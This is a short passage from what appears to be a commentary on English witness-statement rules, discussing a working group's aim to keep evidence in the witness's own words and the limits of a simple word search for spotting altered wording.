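The working group is very unlikely to have wanted that result, since its stated aim was to keep evidence in the witness's own words. It recommended that the rules identify which activities can influence content, so the rule committee could exempt a check that only points out differences from the witness's recorded account. Until then, a cautious English firm could use an ordinary word search, which would reveal the missing "maybe" but not the loss of "Dana told me".
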